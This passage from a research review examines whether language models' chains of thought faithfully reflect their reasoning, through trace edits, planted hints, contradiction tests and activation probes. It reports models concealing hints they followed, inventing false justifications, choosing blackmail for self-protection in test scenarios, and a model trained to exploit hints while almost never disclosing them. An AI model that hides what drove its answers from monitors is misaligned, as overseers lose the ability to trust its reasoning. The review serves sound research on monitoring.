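|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after "the library has 57" and ask for the answer | Whether the model had settled on its answer before the later steps |
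| Inserted mistake | Change the donation from 30 to 40 and let the model finish | Whether the model uses the content of the step |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening steps and let the model finish | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with rows of dots | Whether extra tokens help by themselves |

Filler did not raise accuracy on any test, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' result from the year before. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit of the trace probably did not depend on information hidden in its wording. The paraphrasing model was not given the question, so it could not add a better solution.

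The effects of truncation and inserted mistakes varied widely between tests. The table shows how often each edit changed the answer, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues applied it.

| Test | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
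| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the trace often affected the answer but hardly improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it made the answers worse.

Lanham's group also compared answers given with and without a trace in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, the trace changed the answer less often in the 175-billion-parameter model than in one with 13 billion. This result does not establish their conclusion that larger models reason less faithfully, because a model that can solve a school science question directly will give the same answer with or without a trace, even if its trace describes its reasoning accurately. They acknowledge that they had no separate way of knowing how the model reached its answers.

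Later researchers sometimes use the same edit to answer a different question, so "filler test" can mean different things in different papers. Lanham used the filler test to see whether dots could raise accuracy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses it to test whether the answer depended on the words in the trace. It replaces the whole trace with a single set of three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes.

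### Cutting and cleaning longer traces

The traces in Lanham's experiments averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write far more, and much of it comes after they could already give the right answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures how much an experimenter can cut from the end of a correct trace with the model still answering correctly. For four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the removable share was over 60% in every case, and over 90% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. On the hardest MATH-500 problems it was lower, between 46% and 85%.

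These figures show that the models did not need the later steps, but not that they made no use of them. If a model reaches 87 and then checks its arithmetic, cutting the check does not change the answer, even though the check could have caught an error had there been one. The measure also covers only correct traces, so it leaves out the harmful overthinking that Caldarella and colleagues studied.

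Removing text from the middle of a trace gives better evidence that large models use what they have written. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and looked for failed branches, which are attempts the model started and then abandoned. The model then continued each trace eight times, either with the failed branch in place or with it deleted. Accuracy was higher when the branch was deleted. Both versions gave the model a second chance at the same problems, so the second chance alone can't explain the difference. The failed branch seems to have kept influencing the model after the model abandoned it.

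### Corrupt one step and let the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed the inserted-mistake test into a much larger experiment. They start from a question that the model has answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there. On the library question, the model would receive this:

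> The shelves hold 3 × 24 = 72 books. After lending 15, the library has 57. The donation is twice 15, which is 40.

The continuation then falls into one of three classes.

| Class | Invented continuation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 57 + 30 = 87. | 87 |
| Corrected | Wait, twice 15 is 30, not 40. 57 + 30 = 87. | 87 |
| Followed | 57 + 40 = 97. | 97 |

Deleting the later steps matters because the model could otherwise copy 87 from the original ending. But the question remains visible, so the model can always work the problem out again.

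They applied this to Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Over 21,238 continuations, Gemma followed the error more often on tests where its normal accuracy was lower: in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (86.5% normal accuracy), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BBH (57.9%). It followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the trace, compared with 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through.

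### Difficulty or the type of edit?

These three rates are not directly comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations on GSM8K but used verbal edits on the other tests, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH as the hard counterpart to GSM8K. The table gives the share of errors that Gemma followed.

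| Type of edit | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more often with both types of edit when the problems were harder. The size of the numerical mistake made little difference, since adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it.

Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to all the continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. This seems to understate the importance of the edit. On multistep arithmetic, changing from verbal to numerical edits raised the rate by 46 points, while difficulty added 12 points for verbal edits. The statistical model also treats multistep arithmetic as the hardest level, yet Gemma followed verbal errors there less than half as often as on BBH as a whole. Jia and Mu's own explanation, that a wrong number does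 the most damage when the task is a calculation, fits these results better.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because they all share one format and one set of edits. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where it was 93% accurate, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

Some of this pattern may come from lucky guesses. The experiment keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, and on a hard multiple-choice test more of those answers are guesses. A guess might change after any disturbance to the text, whether or not the error itself influenced the model. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the words introduced by the edit than those with correct answers, but on BBH the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%. Rewording the same step without making it false would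 be a stronger control, because it would show how often the answer changes when no error is introduced.

### Models trained to reason

A second ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B, also followed errors more on the harder tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, followed far fewer.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B followed | Llama-3.1-8B followed | DeepSeek distilled 7B followed |
|---|---|---|---|
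| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning taught the distilled model to check itself. But they edited the numbered steps that the model wrote after its thinking had ended. By then it had probably worked out the solution, so it could resist an error by relying on its earlier thinking. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning model resists an error in the trace it is currently writing, which is the question Sinha and colleagues' work raised.

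The distilled model's accuracy was also unusually low, at 38.5% on GSM8K compared with about 85% in public results. Jia and Mu attribute the gap to having the model always choose the most likely token instead of sampling. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

### A judge's wording can change the result

The answer alone usually shows whether the model followed the error, but telling whether the model ignored or corrected it requires reading the continuation. Jia and Mu used a judge model for this. To check the judge's reliability, they had it reclassify the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, using four different prompts. The share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

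The continuation "57 + 30 = 87" shows how this can happen. The model used 30 instead of the 40 in the corrupted step, without noting the difference. This can correctly be classified as a silent correction under one prompt's terms and as ignoring the error under another's. Two human annotators working from written definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500. They classified most of the disputed cases as ignored, and agreed with the best of the four prompts on 84% of the cases it covered, compared with 63% for the prompt used to produce the published figures.

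The "followed" share was identical under all four prompts because Jia and Mu had left the followed cases out of the rejudging, so the match is no evidence that the share is reliable. The human check did test it, and exposed a problem on BBH. The scoring program had misread some right answers given as words or option letters and marked them wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three tests, the annotators put the "followed" rate at 24% on BBH, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The original labels gave 44% on BBH. The sample is small, but the three tests ranked in the same order as under the original labels.

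A low "followed" rate also doesn't show that the original trace was unfaithful. Jia and Mu make claims only about whether the text constrains the answer.

### Is each step necessary, and is any step sufficient?

Changing one step at a time could show which parts of a trace matter. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, do this with a measure called Step-Level Reasoning Capacity, or SLRC. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer when the model sees that step alone. The score combines them:

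SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six steps changes the answer, and one of the six is enough by itself to produce the answer, SLRC is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. The test needs only ordinary access to a model, so it works on closed systems.

When labeling movie reviews as positive or negative, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They call o4-mini's reasoning genuine because it had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps.

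The library trace shows that a model may have used its steps even when necessity is low. If an experimenter removes the sentence "The donation is twice 15, which is 30", the next sentence, "57 + 30 = 87", still contains the 30. If the experimenter instead removes that last sentence, the model can still add 57 and 30 from the earlier steps. No single removal changes the answer, so necessity and SLRC are both zero, even if the model relied on every step when it first wrote the trace. Unlike Jia and Mu's procedure, this test keeps the later steps, which contain the removed step's results.

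Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this objection. They argue that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a movie review. But they have reversed the inequality. If 0.001 ≤ 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, so there could be only two routes. If each of two routes is enough to give the answer, necessity is zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so redundancy remains a simple explanation for low scores.

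The prompts in this test also show the model the original question. GPT-5.4 can judge a review without any reasoning, so it will give the same label whichever sentence it sees. High sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that the sentence contributed to the label. The test needs a baseline in which the model gets the question but no reasoning steps.

The high scores for o4-mini are suspicious for another reason. Given a review and one reasoning sentence, it returned its original label only 1.6% of the time. A coin toss would do so half the time, so lack of information can't explain the result. It seems more likely that the program often failed to find a usable label in the output and counted that as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty report such a failure for Claude Opus on news topics, where correcting the program that read the answers cut necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Until someone checks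 o4-mini's raw responses, its score is weak support for a conclusion about training.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with redundancy more directly. They corrupt the step under test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps corrupted too. Let P be the model's probability of giving its original answer if it has to answer immediately after the step. The score is

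½ × (|change in P with earlier steps intact| + |change in P with earlier steps corrupted|)

Suppose a library trace reaches 87 and then adds the check "72 + 15 is also 87". If the earlier steps are right, corrupting the check may not change the model's answer. If the earlier steps are wrong, a correct check may still lead the model back to 87, and the second term of the score measures this effect. A step can therefore score highly even when another step duplicates it.

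Redundancy did not explain all the inactive steps. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces mostly preserved its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

However, Zhao and colleagues make the model answer right after each step, so they miss effects that a step has through later text. A sentence in which the model chooses a method might barely change the immediate answer but determine what the model writes next. Later steps scored higher on average, as expected with this method. The 35% is therefore better read as the share of steps with little immediate effect than as the share the model could have left out from the start.

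### Edits that the model would not have written

All these tests give the model text that it did not write. A model that would never write "twice 15, which is 40" might try to correct the sentence or continue incoherently. When Jia and Mu asserted a wrong answer in a GSM8K trace, 97.7% of Llama's continuations were empty. Llama apparently treated the assertion as the final answer and stopped, rather than reasoning from a false step.

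Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. They gave reasoning models an invented scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to protect itself, and another in which it can report wrongdoing. They then inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the traces. Some sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. To get others, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

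The borrowed and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences the model had generated in context had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. An evaluator who used only handwritten edits might have concluded that these traces had little influence on the decision.

Deleting a sentence is also complicated, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more influence. The intervention suggests that "my survival comes first" did little to cause the decision, even though a reader of the trace could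 easily take it for the motive.

Resampling avoids much of the unnaturalness, but it takes a lot of compute. Macar's group, for example, generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Resampling also cannot test an error that the model would almost never make, so an artificial edit may be the only option there. Artificial edits are realistic in one respect, since an agent may have to reason from a false search result or another system's mistaken notes.

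### The trace stays right and the answer gives way

A model can also give an answer that contradicts a sound trace, even when no one has edited the trace. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or popular opinion, or suggested a wrong answer, but offered no new evidence. After each challenge, a judge model read the trace, without the question or the correct answer, and recorded its conclusion. The researchers compared this conclusion with the model's answer.

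In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options and reached C again in a new trace, but its reply to the user gave D as the answer.

On 700 general-knowledge questions, Li and colleagues looked at the first time each correct answer turned wrong. The trace still reached the right conclusion in 50.7% of these cases with thinking on, compared with 12.8% for the written reasoning with thinking off. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 50.0% and 14.6%.

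They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but the raw counts suggest a less alarming reading. On the general-knowledge questions, there were 67 such changes with thinking on and 179 with it off. The percentages therefore correspond to about 34 cases with thinking on, and 23 with it off, in which the trace was right and the answer wrong. Cases in which the reasoning was also wrong or reached no clear conclusion fell from about 156 without thinking to 33 with it, so thinking prevented many more failures than it added.

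The judge's readings seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o reread 100 of the traces that were labelled right but were followed by a wrong answer. It extracted the same conclusion from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. There is much less evidence from other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed a correct answer only 14 times on one test and 17 on the other, so its rates of 85.7% and 52.9% are very uncertain.

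Li's group also tested what Qwen would answer if it had to choose a letter immediately after the trace. In 84% of the cases where the trace was right but the final answer was wrong, the most likely letter was correct. The error may therefore arise in the text the model writes between the trace and the letter.

One attempted repair, rewriting the answer whenever it disagreed with the trace, lowered overall accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by 2.6 points. It corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and turned 56% from right to wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this to traces that discuss both the correct option and the one the user suggested, which could make the rewrite pick the wrong one. But those 56% were right before the rewrite, so in many of the disagreements the trace was probably wrong and the answer right.

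## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on it, but not whether the trace leaves out something else that affected the answer. To look for omissions, researchers need to know at least one influence in advance, so they supply one. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the answer changes to that option. Then they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

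Suppose the library question offers four options: A is 87, B is 171, C is 102 and D is 57. A model answers A. When the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model answers B. Its trace might admit to deferring to the professor. It might also take the donation as twice the remaining stock, arrive at 171 and never mention the professor. The usual score is the disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted option whose trace credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

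This rate ignores answers that the hint does not change, so a system can raise its score by no longer following the hints it would not have disclosed. If a model discloses the hint in 20 of the 50 cases where it switches its answer, and then stops switching in the other 30, its rate rises from 40% to 100%, although it discloses nothing new. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model can reach a perfect score by construction. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that a second model can detect whether an explanation credits the hint.

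Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some of their prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in others, someone suggested an answer. Both features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning rarely mentioned them.

### Six kinds of hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of hint, some pointing to right answers and some to wrong ones.

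| Kind of hint | How it could point to option B |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user or a professor thinks the answer is B |
| Consistency | The conversation contains an earlier answer of B that the model supposedly gave |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in the worked examples and option B in the question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list B as the answer |
| Grader | The prompt includes checking code that accepts only B |
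| Unauthorised access | The prompt tells the model that it has broken into the system, that the answer is B, and that it may decide whether to use this |

Some answers would have moved to the hinted option even without the hint. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that random switches are spread evenly across all options other than the original answer. Suppose 30% of answers move to the hinted option and 10% move to the two remaining options together. Random switching then accounts for about 5 of the 30 points, and the hint for 25. If 10% of all answers move to the hinted option and have traces that cite the hint as a reason, the corrected disclosure rate is 10/25, or 40%, instead of 10/30, or 33%.

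On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces were longer on average when the models didn't disclose the hint, so Anthropic rejects the idea that models leave hints out to be brief. But the models also seemed to disclose hints less often on harder questions, which tend to produce longer traces, so difficulty could account for the difference in length.

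Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems at first made an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclose its use of hints more often, but the disclosure rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the training rewarded wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in more than half of the test settings it disclosed them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not encourage the model to mention the hint.

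### A replication on thirty models

Anthropic's system cards for several later Claude models stated that the models now rarely used such hints, which would leave few cases to examine. A replication in August 2026 found that the models still used them. It covered ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research carried out most of them. The scaffold made some mistakes that the person had to correct, such as a judge prompt that favoured ruling, in doubtful cases, that a model had not disclosed the hint.

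All thirty models followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in the original study. How often a model followed a wrong hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed the user's opinion when it was wrong, but it followed the leaked checking code far more often than any other wrong hint. An evaluation of this model that used only the user's opinion would have had almost no cases to score.

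Open-weight models were the most likely to disclose the hints they followed. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 disclosed them fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. However, all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models return only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. Comparing two kinds of hint within one model is safer than comparing models, provided the summariser treats both kinds alike.

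### Why right hints are hard to score

All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. A right hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it. When the model tries again with the hint, it may solve the problem by itself. Its trace then has no influence from the hint to disclose, but the experiment still counts an undisclosed switch. The usual correction for chance does not remove these cases, because a model that reconsiders is more likely to switch to the right option than to another wrong one.

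Such recoveries are common. Without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly on about 15% of further attempts at questions it had first got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 31%. The replication therefore sampled each of these questions five times without the hint and removed the roughly 41% that the model solved at least once. The median gap fell from 34 points to 19, but all thirty models still had a gap. Some solvable questions must have remained, since a question that a model solves 15% of the time has about a 44% chance of going unsolved in five attempts.

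The judge's criterion also widened the gap. The trace had to mention the hint and depend on it, and dependence is hard to see when sound reasoning leads to the same answer. Counting any mention reduced the original gap to about 21 points. The replication made these two adjustments separately, so combining them might reduce the gap further. The samples were small, with as few as 11 questions for some models.

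Even so, models seem likely to acknowledge wrong hints more often than right ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model has to deal with that conflict somehow in its trace, while a right hint can go unmentioned. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

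One way to avoid the problem is to plant only wrong hints, on questions that the model can already answer. *CRoS* (2026) does this with open-ended questions, where the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. A switch to that answer is then much stronger evidence that the hint had an effect. However, the experiment no longer covers correct hints, which models seem to disclose least.

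### How much depends on the judge

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and disclosed them far more often. Copies of R1 from two hosting companies gave similar results, so a faulty copy is an unlikely explanation. The judge may explain part of the difference in disclosure. On the same traces, measured disclosure was much higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge than with the older Claude 3 Opus, whose figure was close to the original one. Chen and colleagues had not published their judge prompt word for word, so the replication had to use its own. There is no comparable explanation for why R1 followed fewer hints.

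One trace shows how two judges can disagree. The question concerned a competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, and the planted code accepted only the option of asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its trace, R1 argued repeatedly for respecting the refusal. It mentioned the code several times and considered following it, but finally chose to respect the refusal. Its visible answer then recommended a guardian without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because the trace discussed the code and the answer followed it. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued in the trace against relying on the code.

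In a larger study, Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with wrong hints. Excluding the visual hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters predicted very little of this variation. R1 disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice its rate in Chen's study, but Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention.

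*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same cases with another classifier. This classifier counted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor suggested" as disclosing the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three judge models. The table gives the disclosure rates from both methods.

| Kind of hint | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
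| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Young also reports 74.4% for matching phrases without the panel, but his breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The two columns in the table do add up.

The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the phrases and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A claim that one model is more faithful than another may therefore depend on the judge.

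Most of the disagreement over sycophancy concerns traces in which the model mentions the professor's answer, then presents an analysis and claims to have reached the same answer independently. The phrase matcher counts these traces as acknowledging the hint, while Sonnet counts them as omitting it because it finds no sign that the answer depended on the professor. Both readings are reasonable, but they measure different things. The model had given another answer without the hint, so its claim of independence is probably false and the trace is not faithful. But the mention would still alert a reader checking for a hint, so the trace is monitorable for that property. Young had no human labels, so these results can't show which method comes closer to a careful person's reading.

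### What reaches the visible answer

The trace and the visible answer can also differ in whether they mention the hint. *Lie to Me* first reported this gap, finding hint-related keywords in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of visible answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined it case by case in 10,506 answers that matched the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
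|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had keywords in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the keywords appeared in the trace but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models left out of their answers. The keywords include "source", "evaluation", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a discussion of a science question that never mentions the hint. Such words are more likely to appear in a trace thousands of tokens long than in a short answer. The prompt also asked for exactly one option, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for an explanation of what influenced it. Still, a gap this large suggests that someone who reads only the answers will miss many influences that are visible in the traces.

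### Following a hint and concealing it

How often a model follows hints is separate from how often it conceals having followed them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured both in eleven models. They planted wrong hints in 60 GPQA questions per model, choosing questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was average at concealing them. GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number of hints but concealed the largest share of those it followed. After subtracting how often each model chose the hinted option without a hint, the rate of concealed following ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

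They also tested hints that take some work to decode, such as an expression in modular arithmetic whose result identifies the hinted option. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025, from experiments on Gemini models, that a model cannot hide its use of such a hint if it needs the trace to decode the hint. Their argument follows the same logic as the theorems about depth.

For most of the eleven models, the rate of following these harder hints without disclosing it fell to about the rate expected without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always disclosed this in its traces. This is encouraging for monitoring traces for complicated misbehaviour, but the experiment does not show why most models stopped following the hints. The models may have been unable to decode the hints, or less willing to use them once they had to spell them out. Dhoot and colleagues also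 did not test whether a model could write the calculation in a form a monitor would not recognise.

Some models usually mentioned certain hints even though they could decode them without written reasoning, so necessity is not the only reason for disclosure. Training may have given them this habit, in which case further training could remove it. In a case study of OLMo-3, a model with public training checkpoints, supervised training on reasoning examples made the model follow far more hints but also disclose them more openly. The next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, made it follow hints less and conceal them more. The final reinforcement learning stage did not restore the earlier openness.

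### Omission and false reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a trace can omit a hint and still accurately report other parts of the model's reasoning. A network's computation involves a vast number of small influences, and any readable account must leave out most of them. On this view, many traces that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Its main evidence comes from three small Llama and Gemma models. When the hint changed their answers, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it. Replacing such a trace with three dots still changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. A causal analysis also found that part of the hint's effect passed through traces that never mentioned it. These results suggest that a trace can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. But such a trace can still hide an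 influence, such as a hint that determines how the model reads "twice as many".

The paper also sampled each hinted question 128 times to see whether a model that omits a hint in one trace mentions it in another. Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 traces. If every trace had the same chance of mentioning it, that chance would be about 13%, so someone reading a single trace would usually see no mention of the hint. For metadata and visual hints, taking more samples barely raised the chance of a mention, which suggests that those omissions do not come from random variation in what the model includes.

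The objection is strongest when the hint is right, because the derivation may be sound and omit only the fact that a hint encouraged it. It is weaker when a wrong hint changes the model's answer from right to wrong. A trace that supports the wrong option must contain a false or unsupported step, and Anthropic reports that models often invented reasons why the hinted option was correct. Such a trace gives a bad argument and also omits the hint that led to it. In either case, the omission is a failure for a reader who needs to know about the hint.

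### Contradictory answers without a hint

Researchers can also look for contradictions between traces, which requires no artificial hint and avoids the dispute over omissions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They kept only pairs where giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

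For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

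Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions must lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The question it does worse on must be the one whose correct answer goes against that lean. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens was unfaithful on only two pairs, or 0.04%. It did slightly worse with 64,000 tokens, because in its longer traces it invented reasons for a yes or no on some questions it had declined to answer with the smaller budget for lack of information.

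These percentages cannot be compared with the share of hints that models don't mention. The hint experiments count only answers that a hint changed, while this test counts every pair, including those on which the model had no bias to disclose. The test also detects only one kind of influence, so a rate near zero does not show that a model's traces are faithful in general. When Arcuschin's group collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the failed pairs still failed, so some of the original failures were due to chance.

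The contradictions may also arise because changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. Each trace would then accurately report the facts behind its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because models sometimes altered a fact, such as a film's release date, in whichever direction supported the same answer. They also found that a model's activations partly revealed which answer it leaned toward before it had written any reasoning. But that leaning could itself affect which facts the model recalls, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

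## Measurements inside the model

Arcuschin and colleagues found signs in a model's activations that the model leaned towards an answer before it wrote any reasoning. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Researchers need a model's weights to record these numbers, change them, or copy them from one run to another, so outsiders can do such experiments only on open models.

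### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers run a model on many variants of the library question and record its activations just before each trace begins. They also note whether the model interprets the donation in that trace as twice the loans or twice the remaining stock. If a probe trained on some of these runs predicts the interpretation in the others, the activations contained information about the interpretation before the model wrote its first step.

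The model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, a probe could almost certainly detect that an addition problem is about a library, but the setting doesn't affect the sum. A probe can also succeed through a shortcut, such as detecting a token's position in the trace. Researchers check for this by training control probes on altered labels that only the shortcut can predict.

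Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activation while it is running can change its answer. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation. If adding the direction for "twice the remaining stock" changes answers from 87 to 171 more often than adding a random direction of the same size, that direction can influence the answer. This does not prove that the model normally relies on it, because adding a large direction can cause behaviour that would not occur otherwise.

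Patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could save the model's activations just after it writes "The donation is twice 15, which is 30" and insert them into a run where the model must answer immediately. If the answer then changes from a wrong one to the correct 87, the copied activations contained something that helped.

### Answers that are readable before the trace

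Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models without reasoning training, on four kinds of yes/no question. They recorded the activation x at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and built each probe from two averages:

w = mean of x before "yes" answers − mean of x before "no" answers

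The probe predicts "yes" more strongly when a new question's activation points more closely along w. On the same models, Cox and colleagues also replaced traces that had led to right answers, either with dots or with a version that GPT-5 had changed just enough to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
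|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% | 38% |

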